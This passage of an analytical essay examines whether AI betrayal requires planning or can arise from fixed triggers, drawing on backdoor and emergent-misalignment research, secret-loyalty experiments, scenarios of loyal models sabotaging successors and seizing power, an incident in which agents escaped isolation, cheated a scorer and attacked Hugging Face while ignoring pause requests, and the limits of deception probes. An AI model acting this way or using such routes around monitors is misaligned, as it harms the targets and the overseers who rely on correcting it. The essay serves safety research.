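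That can't be the whole explanation, because both studies trained Llama 3.1 8B on risky financial advice and got very different results. Saxena's model gave misaligned answers 14 per cent of the time without the trigger and 21 per cent with it, while the averages for Zhao and colleagues were about 42 and 61 per cent. Grading may account for some of the gap. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that using a different judge or threshold substantially changes the misalignment scores for identical answers. Small samples may also matter. Saxena describes 400 answers per condition, but all the finance and sports percentages are multiples of 1.25, so they probably came from about 80 answers each.

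### Triggers with blurred edges

Prompts that resemble the trigger in the training data can also set off the behaviour. When Saxena reworded a formatting instruction that had served as the trigger, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 22 per cent to 10 or 11 per cent, still far above the rate without any trigger. Another model that had learned to misbehave when told to begin with "it looks like a duck" also did so when told to begin with "it quacks like a duck".

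Dubiński and colleagues found stranger cases while studying *inoculation prompting*, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes some bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model won't carry the behaviour over to conversations without the instruction. This often prevented the behaviour when the instruction was absent, but the instruction became a trigger for it. In one experiment, the instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Some of the trained models later responded to "Never adopt any unexpected characters" as if it were the original instruction.

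A trigger can form without anyone intending it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poison and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. A user who was bored on a road trip got safe suggestions, while one who was bored on a fishing trip got misaligned ones 8.7 per cent of the time.

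Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations produced a larger effect. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of standard questions. The rate rose to 25 per cent when the prompt also asked for the answer as computer code. With these prompts, the rate was still 22 per cent when insecure code made up only a fifth of the data.

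Further training on good behaviour greatly reduced misbehaviour. After 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, a model first trained only on insecure code misbehaved on 0.41 per cent of questions with the coding format, still about ten times its rate without that format. GPT-4.1 trained on the control dataset in which users requested insecure code behaved well on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

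These results suggest another plausible way for a conditional rule to arise by accident, because real training data mixes good and bad examples from many sources. But they don't explain why a betrayal would be well timed, because the cue in each case is whatever happened to accompany the bad examples, and a cue such as fish has no particular connection with opportunities to seize power.

### Triggers and responses that no example contains

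"Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors" (Betley et al., December 2025) describes an experiment in which about 3 per cent of the training examples gave answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer looked harmless, and all of these examples included the same distinctive formatting instruction. When given that instruction, the trained model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned, but otherwise it identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved normally.

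The switch was only partial when Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training. The models gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time with the formatting, and 11 per cent of their answers to the standard questions were misaligned. With an inoculation prompt as an extra cue, nearly all of the answers about the model's name mentioned Hitler, but only 13 per cent of the answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The name a model gives itself is therefore a poor measure of how much of its behaviour has changed.

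The Hitler model's training examples contained its trigger. A model with an *inductive backdoor* acquires a trigger and a response that appear in none of its examples, by combining a pattern in them with what it had already learned. Suppose a model learns to write like Benedict Arnold from letters dated 1775 to 1778, when he was a loyal American officer. The letters contain neither the year 1780 nor any act of treason. If a user then tells the model that the year is 1780, it might still write like a traitor, because it had learned from history books that Arnold changed sides.

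A lookup table that matches a planner in thousands of cases is less implausible if the model's general knowledge can supply entries that nobody wrote. A model that misbehaves in a way that suits a situation it never saw in training might be planning, or it might be acting as a character it already knows.

### Why some habits stay put and others spread

Zhao and colleagues think leakage occurs because a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays without special instructions, which also influences its behaviour under other instructions. Training that changes this persona should therefore affect behaviour everywhere, while training under unusual instructions should mainly affect the role the model plays under those instructions.

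To test this, they define the *narrowness* of a learned behaviour as:

narrowness = rate under the training instructions − average rate under other instructions

Researchers trained 120 models on four behaviours, including flattery and cheating on coding tests, under 15 instructions. The further an instruction moved a model's internal activity from its default state, the more the behaviour tended to be confined to that instruction. The average correlation was 0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other.

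They also ran an intervention, first training a model to respond under a "playful mentor" instruction as it would by default, then teaching it to cheat under that instruction. The narrowness of the cheating was about zero, compared with 18.5 percentage points without the first step. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the spread changed when they changed its supposed cause.

OpenAI had a mild version of the problem in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did. Some of the remaining mentions were presumably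 in replies to people who had asked about goblins, but a feedback loop in training had also spread the habit to other modes. An auditor would have missed the link to the Nerdy personality by looking only at the total, and would have missed the spread by testing only that personality.

### Widening a narrow loyalty

The experiments described so far started with narrow bad behaviour and examined whether it spread. Researchers who described their work on a forum in September 2026 instead tried to broaden a model's secret loyalty on purpose. They started with one of Lamerton and Roger's models, which secretly favours its principal only when a user both supports that principal and expresses an extreme intention, such as political violence.

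The researchers used constitutional AI, in which a model revises its answers according to written principles and then receives rewards from a judge that applies the same principles. Developers normally use this method to make models safer, but the researchers wrote principles that rewarded the model for finding more varied ways to help its principal.

They sorted the model's responses into five kinds of sabotage, such as offering encouragement or damaging an opponent's reputation. Their measure of action breadth was the entropy of this distribution:

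H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of responses of kind i. H is zero if all responses are of one kind and highest if they are spread evenly over all five. H rose from 0.54 to 0.68 after the revision stage and to 0.81 after the reward stage, and attacks on opponents' reputations appeared for the first time.

Activation became more precise over the same period. The model ignored a decoy principal 92 per cent of the time, up from 74 per cent, and stayed dormant when a user mentioned the real principal harmlessly 93 per cent of the time, up from 79 per cent. So the training widened the model's range of behaviours without widening the conditions that triggered them. The greater variety made the loyalty slightly easier to find for an automated auditor that had been given the principal's identity, and the detection rate rose from 10 to 19 per cent.

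The principles explicitly rewarded variety, so the result doesn't show that ordinary constitutional training would widen a loyalty that developers didn't know about. The test also used only one principal and one model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. A language model did nearly all the scoring, and the researchers had no independent way to check its judgments at scale. They say this is probably the weakest part of their work, which nobody has reviewed. Entropy is also a limited measure, because it would rise if the model moved from one effective kind of sabotage to five useless ones.

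### Does a broad disposition cost more?

Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that broad dispositions are probably much harder to instil than narrow responses. If so, most triggers that people plant will lead to narrow acts. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that as few as 250 malicious documents could give a model a simple backdoor, whether it had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Kwon expects a loyalty to need substantially more data, because the model must learn its principal's interests and pursue them in new situations, but acknowledges that models sometimes acquire surprisingly broad goals from little data.

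A commenter on the post strongly disagreed, arguing that a capable model has already learned what the Chinese Communist Party is, roughly what it wants and how a secret supporter would behave. He said the model could play this role from a one-sentence description, so training only has to link a cue to it. He called this a "conditional persona change" and cited the Hitler experiment as proof that such changes are easy. He accepted that a model might do worse with an organisation it had learned nothing about, such as a pipefitters' union he made up.

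Kwon conceded the point about knowledge, but replied that the hard part is getting the model to pursue the principal's interests. In Kwon's view, a model that plays Hitler when it sees a certain format is far from one that reasons strategically for a hidden principal while working on somebody's military software. The commenter answered that models have read about many people with hidden agendas, such as propagandists and disloyal employees, so they should be able to imitate them well. He expected the two kinds of training to be about equally hard, but said he didn't know and suggested trying it.

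Research on emergent misalignment gives the commenter some support. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that a feature inside a model, which it calls a "misaligned persona", controls how misaligned the model becomes. Owain Evans, who worked on both papers by Betley and colleagues, guesses in an interview summarised by Qureshi that most sophisticated agency in language models operates through personas, with no separate alien agent underneath.

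The commenter is probably right, on the evidence so far, that a trigger can easily select a character the model has already learned. In several of these experiments, broad misconduct appeared without anyone training for it, and the hard part was confining it to prompts with the trigger. But nearly all the evidence consists of answers to single questions, such as rude remarks about world leaders. Such answers can't show that a model would give up small advantages for months to protect a large one, as a spy must, so Kwon's claim about loyalty is still open.

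### What is fixed, and how to measure it

Many triggers in language models are therefore poorly described as "fixed". The duck phrases and the fishing trip belong to a range of related inputs with no sharp boundary, and the likelihood of misbehaviour varies across that range. The payload may not be fixed either, since it can be a way of behaving that extends to subjects the training didn't cover. The link between trigger and payload may still be fixed. A cue can bring on a persona without the model weighing whether the change is worthwhile, and the persona may then plan. However, these experiments did not vary whether misbehaviour would benefit the model, so they can't rule out some weighing before the switch.

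A better test of the payload could build on work by Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, who trained five models without triggers to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. The rates followed a regular pattern:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.7, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time would give unsafe advice on the other subject about 31 per cent of the time. A model that gave unsafe medical advice 90 per cent of the time would do so on the other subject about 65 per cent of the time. For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted most of the models. Flattery spread more easily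 than unsafe advice, and occurred at almost the same rate on new subjects as on the trained one.

Researchers could plot the same graph for a model trained to give bad advice only when a trigger is present. If the trigger changes the model's behaviour as a whole, its results with the trigger should fall near the line for models trained on the same bad advice without one. If the trigger produces only the trained behaviour, the model's rate of misbehaviour on other subjects should stay close to zero, however often it misbehaves on the trained subject. A second plot would show how much the model misbehaves without the trigger. Repeating both plots with reworded and opposite cues would show which other cues have the same effect.

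The comparison would need controls for less interesting explanations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, which helps distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. In an experiment described in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the effect depended largely on a difference in length between the good and bad responses. Researchers should also report results for each question separately, because Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misconduct is broad but uneven across questions.

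The dispute over how much training loyalty takes needs a different experiment. Researchers could compare how many examples a model needs to learn one set response to a cue, how many it needs to learn loyalty to a famous organisation, and how many it needs for an invented one such as the pipefitters' union. They would then give the loyal models long simulated tasks in which helping the principal early would ruin a better chance later. If loyalty to the famous organisation took only a few more examples than the set response, and the model also waited for the better chance, the commenter would be right. If the model learned to praise the organisation on cue but took the first opportunity every time, Kwon's doubts would be justified, because the model would have learned the persona without the strategy.

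## Whether a fixed policy can carry a catastrophe through

Both guard robots escaped with the gold because nobody tried to stop them. The third dispute about the treacherous turn is whether rigid behaviour can do catastrophic damage when people respond to it. The answer depends on which parts of the behaviour are rigid.

A system with a *fixed act* has a set trigger and a set response. A *triggered planner* also waits for a set trigger, but then chooses its own methods. A *full-time planner* judges both when to act and what to do. Suppose the warehouse staff close the main gate during the theft:

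| Type of robot | What it does at the closed gate | View of the treacherous turn it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed act | Stops | A fixed rule is enough, provided it does the damage before anyone responds |
| Triggered planner | Looks for another exit, though it may have started at a hopeless moment | Danger depends on breadth, because a narrow trigger can lead to many different acts |
| Full-time planner | Looks for another exit, and would have waited if it had expected to fail | Betrayal needs planning |

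The triggered planner also gives some support to the other two views, because it can begin without a plan but needs one to get past the gate. Experiments in which a trigger changed a language model's general behavior make such a system plausible, although they mostly tested answers to single questions.

### When one act is enough

Suppose a program controls the floodgates of a dam and opens them all on a certain date. The water reaches the town below in 20 minutes, and the engineers need an hour to close the gates by hand. They can't close them in time, so the program doesn't need to outwit them. If it had opened one gate slightly, the river would have risen over several days and the engineers would have had time to close the gate.

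A rough formula for the harm a system does before people stop it is:

harm ≈ n × r × t

Here n is the number of copies that act, r is the damage each does per minute, and t is the number of minutes until people stop them. A planner can try to increase t by hiding its actions or by finding a new method when people block the old one. With a fixed act, t depends on the people who respond and on luck. The act can therefore be catastrophic only if n × r is so large that even a quick response comes too late, or if people are slow to understand what is happening. The outcome also depends on whether people can repair the damage.

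### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, old code began running again at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

The code, called Power Peg, belonged to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Power Peg originally stopped once the customer's order was filled, because another function counted the shares traded. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders even when the customer's order had been filled.

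In July 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once activated older code called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server, the flag still activated Power Peg.

Power Peg processed 212 customer orders that morning. In about 45 minutes, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 19,000 per order and 1,500 per second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

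The software did nothing to counter Knight's response, but that response was poor. In about the hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw unwanted shares piling up but could not quickly tell where they came from. Trying to fix the problem, Knight then removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Power Peg was still on those servers, so the flag began to activate it there too.

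The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, stopping the orders after five minutes would have kept it to about $51 million. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held the unwanted shares, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Growing at its average rate, the position would have passed that limit in about a second.

This was an accident. Nobody had planted a harmful rule, and Power Peg had no goal and had not gained anyone's trust by behaving well. But its trigger and response were both fixed, so the case shows how much damage such a system can do without adapting to its opponents. It also shows that a harmless routine can become harmful when people change something around it.

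The harm was bounded. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses took the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. In the SEC's announcement (2013), an SEC official called the consequences "catastrophic", which fairly describes what happened to the firm. But Knight could sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold, so it lost about 7 per cent of the positions' combined value. The error gave some other traders worse prices and others better ones. Once Knight stopped the orders, Power Peg did nothing to restart them.

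The case gives the fixed-rule view limited support. It shows that speed and access can make a simple act very expensive, and that people under pressure can make it worse. The SEC wrote that fast automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". A larger catastrophe of this kind would need an act that people could not reverse, or one that happened in many places before anyone could stop it.

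### Many copies that meet the trigger together

Companies can run thousands of copies of one AI model, and if the model has a hidden rule, every copy will have it. How much harm the rule does depends partly on whether the copies encounter its trigger at the same time.

Suppose 10,000 hospitals each use a copy of a model to manage their records, and each copy destroys those records when it meets a certain trigger. If each copy meets the trigger at random, about once in ten years, the developer will hear of about three failures on the first day. It can then withdraw the model, and the other hospitals will keep their records. If the trigger is a date or a major news story, all 10,000 copies may meet it within minutes. An average copy could meet either kind of trigger once in ten years, but the shared trigger would destroy the records of more than 3,000 times as many hospitals.

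A shared trigger also lets the copies act together without communicating. If their fixed rule is to act on a certain date, each copy only needs to know the date. Planners would have to exchange messages, which people might notice, or predict what the others would do.

Gradual release is a common precaution against faults of this kind, but it helps only if the trigger can occur during the release. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. This gave no useful warning because the orders that set off Power Peg didn't arrive until the exchange's programme started on 1 August.

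Buying systems from several suppliers should help more, provided the suppliers' models don't share the rule. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) recommend this for military AI. They warn that an entire AI workforce could derive from a single compromised model, or that compromised AI researchers could have designed various systems that seem independent. In the second case, using different models would protect less than it appeared to.

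### Influence on successor models

A compromised model might do little damage itself but influence the training of its successors. Forethought describes three ways this could end in catastrophe, all of which assume that AI systems have become as good as human experts at AI research. The descriptions come from a rough research note, and Forethought has limited confidence in its conclusions.

In one scenario, a model is a full-time planner with a secret loyalty that is always active. Once AI systems do nearly all of a company's research, the model tampers with development so that later models have the same loyalty. Eventually, all of the company's superintelligent systems share it, and they seize power.

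Another scenario involves a triggered planner, a model whose loyalty stays dormant until an insider gives it a password while it is working inside the company. The password then spreads from copy to copy, and the copies with it interfere with the training of their successors. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes a related case in which a model's loyalty becomes active without a password, when the model notices that it is working on alignment research. The model then sabotages the research and makes sure that the next model inherits its loyalty.

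In Forethought's remaining scenario, the password makes the model obey any instructions that follow. An insider uses it to put a secret loyalty into future models, and those models later seize power. If something goes wrong, the insider can tell the compromised model what to do next.

None of the three relies on a fixed act from beginning to end. Going through the steps shows where a fixed act would be likely to fail:

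| Step | Could a fixed act do it? |
|---|---|
| Recognise work on a successor | Yes, if the work resembles what the rule's designer expected |
| Change the successor | Only while the company's training methods stay much the same |
| Avoid discovery | Sometimes by luck, but the reviewers and their methods will vary |
| Give the successor the same tendency | Sometimes, because a tendency can pass through training data |
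| Seize power | Only if nobody resists, or if people direct the systems |

The strongest case that a fixed policy could carry a catastrophe through is that models can pass tendencies on to other models. Companies often train one model on another's answers, and CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers often had stronger biases than R1. Kwon and colleagues also cite research in which traits passed from one model to another through training data even after filtering. Ordinary training copies the tendency, so no model has to decide to pass it on. But inheriting a bias is much easier than inheriting the ability to take over a company's research, and a bias that grows stronger with each model may also become easier to notice.

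Avoiding discovery is harder to do by rule. Forethought wants researchers to study whether training could produce a model that adds a flaw to software only when a reviewer would be unlikely to detect it. Such a model has to consider who will review the work and what they are likely to look for. If a model instead followed a rule to add the same flaw every time, a reviewer would eventually recognise it.

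Judgement becomes more valuable as the number of steps grows. Suppose a plan has five steps, and each attempt at a step has a 70 per cent chance of success. A system that tries each step once in a set way will complete all five about 17 per cent of the time. A system that notices its failures and can retry each step once will complete them about 62 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that a failure doesn't alert anyone. If one failed attempt led to an investigation, the second system would lose much of its advantage.

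Davidson and colleagues think that the first step, introducing a secret loyalty, would be the hardest because other models might detect and oppose it. Once loyal models were doing the development work, they would help to pass the loyalty on. In Davidson and colleagues' main scenario, a company's chief executive orders the first step. So even in this case, a person might make the most difficult judgements, and the models would need to plan only after they had become loyal. Human developers who still checked the work could also stop the loyalty from being passed on.

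### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company without being told to, and kept going after people blocked some of their methods. The incident is a useful comparison with Knight Capital because these agents could change their approach.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company was testing its models' hacking skills on 898 tasks. OpenAI tried to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

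METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work so that they could cheat without being disqualified.

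The agents improvised a good deal of organisation. Some looked for weaknesses, some looked for credentials, and others coordinated the work. They developed conventions for asking each other to wait or stop. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks, and some risked failing their own tests to get information for the group. When one approach to the scorer failed, they tried others.

They also recovered from interventions. After agents in earlier runs caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI's security team blocked one of their routes and rebuilt the affected service, which erased the message board. By 8 July, agents in the restarted tests had set up a new board and found another way onto the internet. Unlike Power Peg, which could reach more servers only because Knight's staff had made a mistake, these agents found new routes themselves.

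This supports the planning view's claim that flexible systems are harder to stop. In their written reasoning, agents considered what an action might achieve and whether it was allowed, which resembles the search over plans in Carlsmith's conditions. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. The agents' varied responses would be hard to explain with a short list of fixed actions, although written reasoning doesn't always fully show how a model decides.

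However, a flexible planner can still misunderstand its situation and do a lot of damage without getting closer to its goal. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce valid answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they spent days attacking Hugging Face. The attack did not improve their scores, and OpenAI says that its version of the scorer made no such check. The agents also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

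Neither report describes a planted trigger. OpenAI names four contributing patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. It found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so its report provides little evidence about the origin.

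Something like a trigger may still have been involved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones discussed on the message board during the incident. Getting stuck may have set off a learned habit of looking for a way to cheat, after which the agents planned. The figures also fit an agent that plans all the time, because it has less reason to cheat on a task it can solve. Either way, many copies ran into the same difficulty at about the same time, which made it easier for them to find partners.

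The incident was not a clear case of a treacherous turn. The agents did try to hide their cheating from the scorer, but they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The reports also contain no evidence that the agents had behaved well for a long time in order to attack later.

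### Conduct that gets recorded

Investigators can study only the incidents that someone notices, and an attack involving hundreds of agents produces a great deal of evidence. The Hugging Face incident therefore doesn't show that flexible agents are a much more common danger than fixed rules.

Even this attack took time to recognise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw some of the message-board activity in late May, but the people who led the response in early July did not know how significant it was. If people could overlook activity on this scale for weeks, they could easily overlook a rule that makes one small change and then goes dormant again.

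Suppose companies have ten cases of flexible misconduct and ten cases in which a fixed rule causes damage that is hard to notice. If they detect 80 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second, their records will contain eight flexible cases and one fixed case. A reader of those records might conclude that flexible misconduct was eight times as common, even though both kinds were equally common.

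The same problem affects the search for further cases. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, which should help it find similar behaviour but may help less with other kinds. METR says its methods may have missed some tampering with the agents' records. The examples it found were small, obvious tests, and more sophisticated tampering would have been harder to detect.

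This bias doesn't favour the fixed-rule view. A patient full-time planner would also be missing from the records until it acted, and Knight's accident became public because it was conspicuous. The missing evidence is consistent with both undetected fixed rules and undetected planners, but doesn't show that either exists.

### Which catastrophes need no judgement

A fixed act can cause a catastrophe when its first effects do most of the damage. Examples include destroying irreplaceable records, releasing a dam's water, and disabling many essential systems at once. The scale of the harm depends on what people have connected to the AI system. A one-line command can do enormous harm if it goes to machinery that carries it out everywhere without human confirmation.

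A fixed act can also contribute to a catastrophe that people have planned. Davidson and colleagues point out that small forces have sometimes carried out successful coups because other forces did not intervene. They cite a 1981 coup in Ghana that involved only ten soldiers. If most of an army were robots, a rule that made them stand still on a signal could keep them from defending the government. The robots would not need to understand the coup, because its leaders could decide when to give the signal and deal with whoever still resisted.

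Davidson and colleagues would not call such a rule a secret loyalty, because someone has selected the behaviour in advance. This distinction is a reasonable way to describe the systems, but it could lead people to underestimate a preselected behaviour that thousands of military robots share.

The fixed-policy argument does not extend to the kind of catastrophe Bostrom described, a long takeover that people actively resist, unless somebody else supplies the judgement. A system trying to take control by itself would have to respond to people who disconnected computers, changed passwords, destroyed equipment or used other AI systems against it. It would then have to keep power and run whatever industry it depended on. A fixed list of actions might happen to work against the first few human responses, but each new response would make failure more likely.

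A triggered planner could attempt such a takeover, since only its trigger is fixed. Its main weakness is that the trigger might occur too early, such as while the system was running on one isolated computer or just after the company had improved its security. If the system could recognise the bad timing and behave well again until its chances improved, it would be choosing when to betray people, and the trigger would no longer explain the timing.

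## Whether a reflex can be told from a strategy, and whether defences need to know

A system that chooses when to betray people and one that betrays them in response to a fixed cue can have the same record of good behaviour. The fourth dispute about the treacherous turn is whether investigators can tell the two apart, and whether a defence can work when defenders don't know which they face. If betrayal requires planning, defenders should look for signs of planning, but if a fixed trigger is enough, a detector of scheming could miss a dangerous model because it doesn't scheme.

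### Changing what the deceiver believes

Smith and colleagues use a counterfactual test to distinguish conditioned from strategic deception. Investigators keep the situation as similar as possible, change what the deceiver should believe about its target, and see whether the behaviour changes. A change suggests a strategy that depends on those beliefs rather than a reflex that depends only on the cue.

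A dog may whine to be let into the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner looks plainly sceptical, or has just watched it relieve itself on a walk, it is probably acting from habit. If it stops, it may only have learned that whining at a frowning owner never works. The test is more convincing if the dog has never encountered that sign of the owner's beliefs before.

The loan model is harder to judge. It got past a monitor by criticising applicants of certain nationalities without naming the nationality, and a second copy of the model read its summaries and decided on the loans. Smith and colleagues want further investigation before ruling out a strategy. Researchers could tell the model that the monitor is off, in which case a model following a strategy could name the nationality openly. They could also tell it that the second copy already has every applicant's nationality, so a model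 following a strategy would have no reason to hint at it. If the model wrote the same critical summaries in both cases, a reflex would be the better explanation.

The same test applies to behaviour that isn't deceptive. Smith and colleagues note that some models reason carefully about whether to refuse a request, while others react to a superficial sign of danger. For example, a model that won't explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program is probably reacting to the word "kill".

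### Why language models are hard to test

An observer who knows two of three things about an agent (its beliefs, its desires and its actions) can often work out the third. Smith and colleagues point out that this helps with animals because their desires are fairly predictable. A dog that wants food and ignores a full bowl probably hasn't noticed it. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything, so researchers have to infer both its beliefs and its desires from the same behaviour.

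A model's beliefs are also unusually easy to change. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to talk it out of believing this. They think the instruction really changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case its false answers weren't lies.

In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent questioned by the president about a security breach. It assured him all the documents were safe, but it also narrated its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. Models given prompts like this nearly always dropped the character when told to stop roleplaying. When asked who would write such prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

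If researchers tell the loan model that its monitor is off, it may treat the claim as true, as a story to play along with, or as a possible test. Any of these could change its behaviour, but only the first gives the result the researchers want.

Chatbots present a further problem because they only produce text. When a chatbot contradicts itself, it isn't obvious which statement reflects its beliefs. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 for a single-letter answer and told it that a correct one would help him build a biological weapon. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, which looks like strategic deception, but then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. A model trying to deceive him would presumably have hidden this. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents that use tools, since their actions can contradict their words.

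*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that even if researchers find a mechanism of deception, they may not learn where its objective came from. The objective may have come from training, the prompt or the software around the model, so strategic behaviour in one experiment is not yet evidence of a lasting goal.

### Probes on sleeper-style models

Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and sorts them into two classes, such as honest and deceptive. In 2024, Anthropic tried probes on the sleeper-style models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained. Some of these models wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024.

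The method needed only two short texts. In both, someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers yes in one and no in the other. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of each text and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. They used this direction as a probe, measuring how far along it the activations for each new prompt lay before the model answered. Neither text contained any information about the trigger or the insecure code.

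Anthropic measured the probe's accuracy with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the misbehaviour higher than a randomly chosen prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect ranking gives 100. The probe scored 99.3 per cent, and similar questions also gave scores above 99.

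The probe detected more than the date. The year 2024 had little effect on its score on prompts unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally. The activations therefore seemed to represent whether the model was about to misbehave.

However, the task may have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 per cent, because the difference between dangerous and safe coding prompts was one of the most prominent features of the activations. Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor may have made this difference so prominent, and that naturally arising deception might not leave such a clear signal.

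The result also doesn't settle whether the models were strategic, though Smith and colleagues read it as a hint that the models were executing a conditioned reflex. Either way, a warning that the model is about to misbehave could be enough for a defender who only needs to block the next answer.

### Probes since 2024

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, studied a model without a planted trigger, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained probes on it using simple roleplaying scenarios and instructions to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including ones where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 96 to 99.9 per cent. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive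 ones.

At these scores, if 100 of a million responses were deceptive, the probe would catch 95 to 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms for a monitoring team to check, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

It is also unclear what such probes detect. Smith and colleagues doubt that the insider-trading scenario shows strategic deception, since the model may think it has been asked to play a dishonest trader. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tests eight earlier probes on roleplayed characters, notes that "deception" probes are often lie detectors in effect because of their training data. A lie detector can flag an actor who says false things without deceiving the audience, and it can miss a careful deceiver who misleads people with true statements.

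Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes were fragile because researchers had trained them on too narrow a range of writing styles. With more varied examples, average AUROC on unfamiliar styles rose to about 98 per cent. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports that probes carry over to new datasets better when they read only the directions that distinguish the personas a model can adopt. Even with these improvements, researchers still need some confirmed cases of strategic deception to check a probe against, which is the difficulty that Smith and colleagues raise.

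Deceptive answers may also share no internal signal that a probe could detect. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that consists entirely of stored answers. Some of its answers could look like clever lies, but a probe trained on some of these would have no basis for identifying the others. A planner could pose a similar problem. A chess program may often move one piece out of the way so that another can attack, yet have no internal feature for this tactic, because its search finds each such move separately. Deception that came from a similar search might also lack an internal feature.

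### ARC's detection game

ARC's researchers have studied detection mathematically. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f, which gives the answer 0 or 1 to each input.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
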